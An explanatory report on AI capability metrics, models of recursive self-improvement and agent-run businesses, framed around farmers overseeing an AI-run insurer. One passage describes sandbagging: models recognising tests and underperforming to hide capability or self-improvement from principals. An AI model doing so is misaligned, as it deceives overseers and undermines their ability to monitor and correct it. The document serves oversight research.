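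These estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues took the results from other papers, have limited confidence in any single figure, and didn't count the cost of labor. The gains are also often narrow. Learning to use a calculator, for example, doesn't necessarily make a model better at negotiating, whereas more pretraining tends to help with many tasks at once.

More recent data confirm that post-training can produce large gains. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. But the large-scale reinforcement learning behind these gains probably cost far more than the fine-tuning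 in the table.

### An index that combines many benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. No single benchmark can compare models for long, because early models fail nearly all of its tasks and later ones pass nearly all of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Researchers also use the ECI when modeling recursive self-improvement.

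The index relies on item response theory, a method that testing agencies use to compare students who sat different exams. In its simplest form, it assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows this curve:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a measures how sharply scores rise with capability. If C equals D, the expected score is 50%. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this method can score a model that has taken only some of the tests. Two models with no test in common can be compared through other models that share tests with both.

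Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 in November 2025, with a range of about 152 to 158. It also found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before that. By late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

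The points have no meaning outside the scale, so the farmers couldn't say whether three more points were worth $700,000. They could only compare the gain with other models' gains over the same period.

### How long a task AI can complete

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to an AI model, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the time people needed for tasks on which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

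*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. By then METR had few tasks left that were hard enough to separate the best models, so the second figure could be anywhere from 5.3 hours, barely an improvement on Opus 4.5, to 66 hours.

A claims handler that succeeds half the time would be useless, so the farmers would want the horizon measured at a higher success rate. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues estimated that the leading model's horizon at an 80% success rate was only 1 hour and 10 minutes.

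The growth rate has also changed. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated that horizons had historically doubled about every 210 days, but took about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Some doublings are harder than others, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

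*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR updated its tests in November 2026, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of the new tasks, models had to design new evaluations for METR, and its staff didn't consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

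### The compute needed for a fixed score

Another option is to hold the score constant and measure how much less compute it takes to reach it. Chan and colleagues include this among their metrics:

efficiency gain = compute needed for the score last year ÷ compute needed for it this year

If the insurer needed 100,000 chip-hours last year to train a model that assesses 90% of photographs correctly, and needs 50,000 this year, the gain is 2. Chan and colleagues recommend reporting this gain separately for training and inference. They rate the metric as moderately to highly feasible because companies can make partial estimates from past runs, but a precise figure could require training extra models just for the comparison.

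The metric doesn't measure the best performance an organization can reach. Reaching a score of 50% could become cheaper every year while the best model stayed at 75%. The metric also doesn't identify the cause of a gain, which may be better data, better algorithms or a larger scale. In one comparison that Chan and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind most language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at one scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times more compute. A small insurer therefore can't assume that a developer's efficiency gains apply to its own models.

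Epoch AI estimates efficiency for the whole industry by combining capability scores with data on training compute, which separates the effect of more compute from that of better software. This works only if the compute figures are right. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 100 trillion trillion operations in training, far less than outsiders had assumed. If outsiders thought a model took four times as much compute as it did, they would underestimate its efficiency by a factor of four. The farmers could avoid this problem by using suppliers' invoices.

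### The debate over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed using a different measure, perplexity, to limit how capable AI becomes. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better. Researchers often report the exponent instead, which they call log-perplexity or pretraining loss.

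In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for using perplexity as the measure on the grounds that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining and other methods mainly harness it. OpenAI therefore published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the yearly fall in perplexity rose from about 2% to about 14%. But OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the change is a measurement artifact.

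Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called on AI laboratories to agree on limits to how capable superintelligent AI gets. Under their proposal, a laboratory would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic four days later. Kaplan, its chief science officer, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but objected that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Faisal gives the figures, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI:

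| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well but differ by 22 points in capability. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) explains that such a limit might also encourage laboratories to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, or to use the waiting time to find better training methods.

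Loss can also be a misleading measure of skill. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the model with the lowest perplexity isn't always the most accurate, because perplexity also depends on confidence. Suppose one model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly but is always 99.9% confident, while another answers 70% correctly and is always 70% confident. The first has a perplexity of 2.0 and the second 1.84, so the less accurate model looks better. Scores from different laboratories also aren't directly comparable, because each laboratory uses its own text and splits it into tokens in its own way.

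Perplexity may still be a better basis for a limit than compute. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient use of compute, which a limit on compute would miss. Kaplan would combine loss data with a capability score after post-training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

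The objection about reinforcement learning matters even more for the hail insurer. As long as the insurer only post-trains the same base model, that model's pretraining loss won't change, however good its AI becomes at planning.

### How capability tests fail

The ECI was designed to cope with benchmarks that no longer measure progress, but the farmers' own tests would develop the same problem. Understanding AI reports that on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating, and AI companies have stopped reporting the results. If the insurer's test for photographs had the same ceiling, a better model would score barely higher and look like a waste of money. Models may also have seen the questions in training,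 which would inflate their scores.

An organization can also raise its score by letting a model work longer or make more attempts. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* finds that, between scores of about 20% and 80%, the cost of each further point typically grows exponentially. The farmers should hold the amount of inference per task constant, or they might mistake higher spending on computing for a better model.

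High general scores also don't guarantee better results in the work that principals want. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and Hong reports that none met its standard for employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index. Reinforcement learning has brought the fastest gains where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and math, and is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm. Working out a fair settlement for half-flattened barley may be closer to the second kind of work.

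A model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Chan and colleagues warn that the most advanced models increasingly recognize tests for misaligned behavior and change their behavior accordingly. Tests of capability have the same weakness. An insurer that wanted to hide its self-improvement would have a reason to do badly on planning tasks and well on claims. A test can prove that a model has a skill but not that it lacks one. It would be suspicious if the insurer's system did worse at planning than the base model it was built on.

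Finally, the improvement may come from a supplier. If the insurer rents a base model and the developer replaces it with a better one, the insurer's general capability can jump in a day without any spending on self-improvement. The farmers can measure what the insurer added by giving the same tests to the unmodified base model and to the insurer's complete system, including its tools and instructions, and comparing the scores.

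### A paired test for an AI-run organization

The farmers could use these failures to design a better test. It would compare growth in general capability with growth in performance on the commissioned work, and it would need four things:

- A general test of skills such as planning, negotiation and programming.
- A commissioned-work test, made up of recent claims that independent assessors have also judged.
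- The same limit on inference every year.
- An auditor who chooses new tasks of similar difficulty each year and keeps them secret from the insurer's systems.

The table shows how the two results can part over two years, although the insurer spends 20% of its budget on self-improvement throughout.

| | Self-improvement share | General tasks solved | Claims settled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 30% | 90% |
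| After two years, if the insurer concentrates on claims | 20% | 45% | 96% |
| After two years, if it concentrates on planning | 20% | 70% | 91% |

Odds, the number of successes divided by the number of failures, are a better way to compare these gains than percentages, because going from 90% to 95% halves the errors while going from 50% to 55% removes only a tenth of them. If the insurer concentrates on claims, its odds rise by a factor of 2.7 on claims and 1.9 on general tasks. If it concentrates on planning, they rise by a factor of 1.1 on claims and 5.4 on general tasks. The spending share is the same in both cases, so a principal who only counted money would miss the difference.

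Some general improvement is normal even at a loyal organization. Amin (2026) compared 34 models from 10 laboratories on a coding benchmark and a science benchmark and found a correlation of 0.72, so models that score higher on one usually score higher on the other. Amin then measured how far each release departed from this trend, which indicates what its developer emphasized. The farmers could do the same by giving both of their tests to a dozen models that anyone can rent. If the insurer's system scored much further above the trend on general tasks than any of those models, its development would have favored general capability over claims work.

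A departure from the trend doesn't prove drift. In Amin's data, the relationship between the two skills was five times as steep at Google as at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, so ordinary differences in strategy can be large. Accuracy on claims may also have a ceiling. If the photographs are so unclear that independent assessors agree on only 92% of them, a score of 91% leaves little room for improvement. That would be an innocent reason for the flat result, but the farmers should ask why the insurer is still spending $900,000 a year on the photograph model.

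The result can depend heavily on how much of the gain came from the supplier. Suppose the insurer's system and its rented base model both solved 30% of the general tasks at the start, and new versions of the base model now solve 65% without any help from the insurer. The insurer's own work then multiplied the odds of solving a general task by only 1.26, rather than 5.4. The insurer would have gained little on either test for its $2 million a year, which looks more like waste than drift.

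The samples also have to be large enough. With a separate sample of 400 claims each year, the standard error of the difference is about two percentage points. A rise from 90% to 96% would be clear, but a rise to 91% could easily be chance.

The farmers would still need the spending figures, because a failed $1 million training run wouldn't change either score. Even if a run succeeded, the scores would change only after the model existed, whereas the farmers could learn about the run beforehand from a budget.

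## Models of recursive self-improvement and what a rising share would signal

If the hail insurer's spending on its own AI rose from 20% to 35% of its budget, the farmers who own it might worry both about the money and that the rise could be an early sign of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) presents a series of models of this process that directly include one kind of spending share.

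METR notes that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others use it only for AI that improves itself without human help. Cunningham and colleagues instead study self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips.

### How the feedback loop works

The model starts with algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Better algorithms produce a more capable AI from the same chips, and that AI can do more of the research that improves the algorithms. But the easiest ideas tend to come first, so each further improvement takes more effort, which works against this loop.

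Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of each link by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output changes when one input grows by 1% and the others stay the same. Elasticities multiply along a chain. If making algorithms 1% more efficient makes a model 2% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.3%, then the 1% gain in efficiency speeds up discovery by 0.6%.

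The loop sustains an acceleration if the total effect is greater than 1%. Suppose algorithms have become twice as efficient. To keep growing at the same percentage rate, they now have to improve by twice as much each year in absolute terms. If the yearly improvement more than doubles, growth speeds up, and if it less than doubles, growth slows down. The condition is therefore:

s + r × e × c > 1

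- s is the percentage by which discovery speeds up when algorithms are 1% more efficient and research effort stays the same. It is low if ideas are getting harder to find.
- r is the percentage by which discovery speeds up when research effort grows by 1%.
- e is the percentage by which research effort grows when AI is 1% more capable.
- c is the percentage by which capability grows when algorithms are 1% more efficient.

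As long as s is below 1, subtracting it from both sides and dividing by (1 − s) gives a product of three terms:

[r ÷ (1 − s)] × e × c > 1

The term in square brackets is the return to research. It is useful because we can estimate it without measuring r and s separately. If progress has been steady, the return equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency and effort both tripled every year, the return would be 1.

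### Why a spending share appears in the model

The hardest term to measure is e, the effect of more capable AI on research effort. Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating it from a laboratory's accounts, using a standard result about cost-minimizing companies.

Suppose a laboratory spends $50 million on experiments, $30 million on researchers and $20 million on inference for AI agents that do research. If it spends its money well, the last dollar in each category adds the same amount of research effort, because otherwise the laboratory could get more by moving money between categories. Increasing everything by 1% would cost $1 million and add 1% to research effort. Increasing only inference by 1% would cost $200,000, a fifth as much, so it would add 0.2%. An input's share of the cost therefore equals its elasticity.

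More capable AI has a similar effect to more inference. Cunningham and colleagues represent the AI workforce as the amount of inference multiplied by capability to the power γ (gamma). A 1% gain in capability is then worth γ% more inference, which gives:

e = γ × inference's share of research spending

In this formula, inference means the work of research agents and excludes the rollouts of reinforcement learning.

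The share measures how much a little more AI labor would add, not how much the laboratory would lose if it had none. Electricity is a small part of an office's costs, but nobody could work there without it. Similarly, a laboratory could depend completely on its agents while spending only a few percent of its budget on them.

The result also assumes that the laboratory spends its money well. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if it doesn't, the shares still show how valuable the laboratory believes each input is. In an AI-run organization, that belief may come from the same AI systems that the inference spending pays to run. A high inference share could then mean either that the agents are useful or that they overestimate their own usefulness.

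### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because estimates suggest that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate c at about 6.5 from the index's relationship to training compute. The condition then requires e to be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

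Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual effect from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025 that had no clear effect on productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the 15% threshold, and the survey probably overstates the gain. At 15% per point, the staff would have become roughly ten times as productive.

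METR separately estimated that the pace of research at Anthropic had doubled by October 2026, which supports the same conclusion. A doubling over 16 points is about 4% per point, and even a tripling, the top of METR's range, is about 7%.

These are averages, though, and the condition depends on what the next point will add. If the first ten points had no effect and the last six produced the whole fourfold gain, each of those six added about 26%, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is probably increasing. METR calls the calibration "very loose" and says it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

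The return to research is just as uncertain. The paper cites estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency that range from 1.5-fold, for pretraining at small scale, to tenfold, for all of AI training. With tenfold growth and the same research inputs, the return is about 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold falls from 15% to about 7% per point, which is below the survey's 9%. With 2.5-fold growth, one estimate for pretraining the largest models, the return is about 0.8 and the threshold rises to about 18%.

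Cunningham and colleagues don't calculate how large the inference share would have to be, but anyone can work it out from their figures. They derive a γ of 0.15 to 0.3 from earlier research, so one more point on the index is worth between 16% and 35% more inference. The share needed is 1 ÷ (return to research × γ × 6.5):

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Inference share needed if γ is 0.3 | Inference share needed if γ is 0.15 |
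|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 | 51% | 103%, which is impossible |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 45% | 90% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 24% | 49% |

The table assumes that research inputs triple every year. With the paper's main figures (first row), an AI laboratory would have to spend at least half its research budget on AI agents, and at the low value of γ no share would be enough. The range is so wide that a principal shouldn't treat any one percentage as an alarm level.

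By the same formula, the survey's gain of 9% per point implies that inference took 29% of research spending if γ is 0.3, or 58% if it is 0.15. Both shares seem much too high for a time when coding agents were new. Either the staff overestimated their gains, γ is higher than earlier research suggests, or laboratories were spending far less on agents than would have been worthwhile. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the actual share and ask AI companies to publish it.

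### What AI developers have disclosed

The closest public figure comes from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which announced a new family of models. It states that the share of research compute devoted to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't give the share itself, which must have started at 1% or less because it can't now exceed 100%. But a rise from 0.02% to 2% would mean something very different from a rise from 0.5% to 50%.

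In 2024, compute was about 64% of OpenAI's R&D spending ($5 billion out of $7.81 billion). At that ratio, using 50% of research compute for inference would take about 32% of R&D spending. Inference would have to use 80% of research compute to reach 51% of R&D spending.

Over the same six months, OpenAI's internal use of agents, measured in tokens, grew only about 22-fold. The two numbers don't have to match, because the token count may include teams such as sales and finance, and newer models may use more compute per token. OpenAI cautions that these figures measure adoption, not research progress. It also tested its models on tasks from its own AI research, such as debugging training systems and improving another model. The main GPT-5.6 model scored 57.9%, compared with 41.7% for its predecessor.

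In June 2026, Anthropic published more about results, but not the share of its research spending that went to agents. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. If writing code had been half of an engineer's work and became eight times as fast, the whole job would be only 1.8 times as fast.

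On a standard test in which Claude rewrites the training code for a small model, the average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. That test has a fixed goal, and Claude's record is more mixed when it has to choose what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and a second copy of Claude judged that Claude suggested a better next step in 64% of them. In another 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

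Chan and colleagues' capital share of AI research, meaning compute's share of R&D spending, is easier to calculate from a company's accounts. It should rise as AI takes over work from people. At OpenAI it seems to have fallen from about 64% in 2024 to between 45% and 55% in 2025, even as coding agents spread quickly. The figures come from different documents, so part of the drop may not be real. But a fall would also fit Chan and colleagues' expectation that human labor becomes more valuable until automation is complete, because people are still needed for the steps that delay the rest of the work, and paying them more lowers the capital share.

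In an AI-run organization, the capital share is close to 100% from the start because there are hardly any salaries to replace, so it can't rise much however strong the self-improvement loop becomes.

Chan and colleagues also mention a broader version by the economist Phil Trammell, the network-adjusted capital share. It measures how far a process could sustain itself without human labor anywhere in its supply chain. Suppose a laboratory spends 75% of its research budget on compute, but 30 cents of every dollar it pays for compute goes to people who design chips, build data centers or run power plants. The adjustment lowers its capital share from 75% to 52.5%. In an interview with Forethought, Trammell discusses how to measure whether capital is becoming "truly self-replicating". A figure near 100% would suggest that it is. If the hail insurer rented its model from a developer with thousands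 of employees, its network-adjusted share would be much lower than its ordinary capital share.

### Whether scarce compute would stop the loop

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. If millions of AI researchers had to share today's chips, most of them might spend their time waiting for results. Economists describe this with a production function:

speed of progress = [½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

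K is compute for experiments, L is research labor (human or AI), and ρ (rho) measures how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, even unlimited labor can't raise the speed of research above a ceiling while compute is fixed. Studies of American manufacturing suggest a ρ of about −0.4 for labor and machinery. In AI research, the same value would limit progress to about six times its current speed until compute increased.

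Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the manufacturing figure is a poor guide to AI research. Factories rarely change their ratio of workers to machines by more than a factor of two, whereas AI could multiply research labor by many thousands. The factory studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. And better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments.

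Experiments close to the size of the largest models need more compute as models grow, and a skeptic can argue that only these experiments count. Davidson answers that the number of them the world could run has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which puts the ceiling at 32 times the current speed or higher. In 2025, Davidson gave a 10% to 40% chance that better software alone would bring gains equivalent to 100,000 times more training compute in less than a year.

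Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to use changes in relative prices to estimate how easily labor can replace compute in AI research. According to Cunningham's paper, the results were inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether larger models require larger experiments. The paper suggests randomly varying how much labor and compute research teams get or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice as much of either.

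Trammell argues in a report for Epoch AI that progress may depend not just on compute but also on how well an organization can divide research among millions of AI workers and combine the results.

The inference share could help settle the dispute. Suppose a laboratory spends half its research budget on AI labor and half on experiments, and its AI workforce then becomes 100 times as productive while its compute for experiments stays the same. In the formula above, a ρ of −0.4 would reduce AI labor to 14% of the optimal budget, because the laboratory would need more experiments much more than it needed more agents. At a ρ of 0, the share would stay at 50%. A falling share could therefore mean that the loop is running into a bottleneck, even if agents are doing more work than ever. A rising share is harder to interpret because it also occurs when agents take over tasks from staff, which probably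 explains most of the rise at OpenAI.

The loop can also stall because AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose a training run has two stages that cost $50 million each, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The run still costs $50.5 million, so overall efficiency has only about doubled. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, since progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI can improve the other stage too.

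There is some evidence that more inference already brings diminishing returns. The paper describes an experiment by METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. People can speed it up for about $2,500 per 1% improvement. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but nearly stopped finding more after a few thousand dollars per run. If a laboratory kept paying for inference beyond that point, its share would rise while its research barely progressed.

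Inference may also become cheaper. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 autonomously made several improvements to the efficiency of its own inference. Such improvements create a second loop, in which agents make their own labor cheaper and the savings pay for more agents. Cunningham and colleagues show that this second loop could push the two loops together past the threshold even if the main loop falls short, although the plateau in METR's experiment suggests that the second loop is weak for now. Cheaper inference would also distort the share. If inference became ten times cheaper and the laboratory used only five times as much, spending on it would halve.

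### Whether the share leads or lags

A laboratory pays for internal inference before it sees the progress that inference helps produce. Its agents first write code and run experiments, then the laboratory trains a model with the improved algorithms, and only then can anyone test the result. A monthly report of inference spending would therefore lead capability scores by months, and a budget for next year's inference would lead them by more.

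But the share rises only after agents become good enough to be worth paying for, which is the change that matters most. Chan and colleagues warn that many of their metrics record automation that has already happened, and that by the time the trend looks worrying, there may be much less time to intervene. Tests of AI on research tasks can detect this change earlier, but they are a poor guide to what happens in practice.

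Chan and colleagues also warn about the last bottleneck. Suppose agents do 95% of research tasks 50 times as fast as people did, and people still do the other 5% at the old speed. Research is then about 14 times as fast overall. When agents take over the last 5%, it becomes 50 times as fast, so the largest acceleration could come with one of the smallest changes in the automated share of tasks. Anthropic has already met a bottleneck of this kind, because its people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

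Progress can accelerate even if the share stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues include an economic loop in which more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. A developer that always spent 60% of its budget on R&D could therefore speed up as its budget grew.

### Which part of the spending to watch

The total self-improvement share is a poor measure of the loop, because it combines inference with training runs, experiments, data and salaries. The table shows two changes at the hail insurer, which starts by spending $2 million of its $10 million budget on its own AI. In the first, it doubles its spending on training and experiments and cuts other work to stay within that budget. In the second, AI agents take over most of its engineers' work.

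| | At the start | Larger training runs | Agents replace engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and experiments | $1.5 million | $3 million | $1.5 million |
| Engineers and data | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $0.1 million |
| Inference for research agents | None | None | $0.4 million |
| Self-improvement share | 20% | 35% | 20% |
| Capital share of AI research | 75% | 86% | 95% |
| Inference share of research spending | 0% | 0% | 20% |

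The capital share rises in both cases, but the self-improvement share rises only in the case where people still do all the research. Only the inference share shows that the insurer's AI has started to develop itself, so the farmers should ask for it separately.

An inference share of 20% still wouldn't mean that the insurer was close to self-sustaining acceleration. The three terms multiply to 0.39 with the paper's main figures and the higher γ, and those figures describe developers that train their own frontier models. An insurer that fine-tunes a rented model can't improve the algorithms behind it, so its loop would be weaker. The farmers are much more likely to lose money to agents that do unnecessary research.

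A principal of a large AI developer has more reason to worry about acceleration, but might not benefit from it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Recursive self-improvement needs only the narrow ones. A developer's models could quickly get better at speeding up training code while improving slowly at whatever its customers pay for, so a high inference share doesn't show that customers will get better products.

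The share also doesn't show whether an organization is loyal, because a loyal insurer would also replace its engineers with agents if they did the same work for less. The farmers could learn more by halving the agents' budget for a few months. This cut should reduce research effort by about 13% if the insurer has been spending its research money well and inference takes 20% of it. If the photograph model keeps improving just as fast, the agents were probably working on something else, or on nothing useful.

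## Experiments with AI agents that run businesses or improve themselves

Researchers have not watched AI agents divide money between a client and themselves. Such an experiment would give the farmers a better idea of what to expect from cutting the agents' budget. Two kinds of experiment come close. In one, agents run real or simulated businesses, and in the other, they rewrite their own software to become more capable.

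### Shops and cafés run by agents

The best-documented AI-run businesses of 2026 belong to Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI models by putting them in charge of things. In *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), co-founder Lukas Petersson says the company's shops and cafés have no human decision-makers. A lead agent acts as chief executive, and other agents handle purchasing, customers and deliveries.

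The startup signed a three-year lease for its San Francisco store, Andon Market, and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, with instructions to open a store and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). By August the store had made sales but no profit. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the store beyond marketing the startup. A reporter who visited in September found no customers, according to Slashdot's summary, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

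People still make some of the important decisions. Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it while one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to check its rules. People at the lab then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs is also the staff's legal employer. The store probably counts as an AI-run organization, because Luna makes most of the daily decisions, but its principals watch it far more closely than 20,000 farmers could watch an insurer.

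Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini, ran Andon's café in Stockholm with a budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the café took in $5,700 in roughly its first month and spent more than $16,000, some of it on setup. Mona bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon employee blamed the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. When an old order dropped out of the window, Mona could no longer take it into account.

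Luna might have been able to use its card to buy software or computing for itself, but the purchases Stan describes were for the shop. Both agents lost track of their own decisions, so a better memory would have been worth buying. If they could have bought one, they were spending too little on improving themselves.

Another Andon agent did spend money on developing AI. Bengt works in the startup's office and has a camera, a terminal for writing code and permission to spend. *When AI Agents Run Businesses* (2026) reports that one of its tasks was to train a model to recognize employees' faces, and that it offered to buy them things from Amazon in return for training data. Andon apparently wanted the model, so the farmers would classify this as commissioned improvement. The case also shows that an agent with a budget can buy training data in ways that don't look like AI spending, since these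 purchases would appear in the accounts as gifts to staff.

### Project Vend

Andon Labs began with a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). In the first phase, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month under the name Claudius. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes far below cost.

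For the second phase, the two companies switched to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. They also gave Claudius a web browser, a customer database and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Losing weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London.

Better AI helped the shop, but Claudius didn't choose or pay for any of it. Anthropic withheld a payment interface so that a person would check each purchase. It is hard to tell which upgrade was worth the money, because several changed at once and the employees grew tired of demanding discounts. According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was an instruction to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, which must have cost almost nothing.

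The companies also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. Anthropic suggests that Cash shared many of Claudius's weaknesses because both ran on the same model. An insurer that let one AI system approve another's training budget might have the same problem.

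The agents Cash and Claudius sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". These messages only wasted tokens, but a compute log would show them as a rise in internal inference with no matching rise in sales, the pattern Chan and colleagues associate with AI taking over research.

### Simulated businesses

Simulations let researchers compare models under the same conditions. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes an Andon Labs benchmark in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The agent has to deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund requests, and its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led an earlier ranking with $7,204, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*.

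The most capable model doesn't always earn the most. AI Engineer (2026) describes a chart, shown at a mid-2026 conference, in which Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first and GPT-5.5 overtook the newer Claude Fable 5 late in the year. Anyone who paid to upgrade from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 would have lost money on this job.

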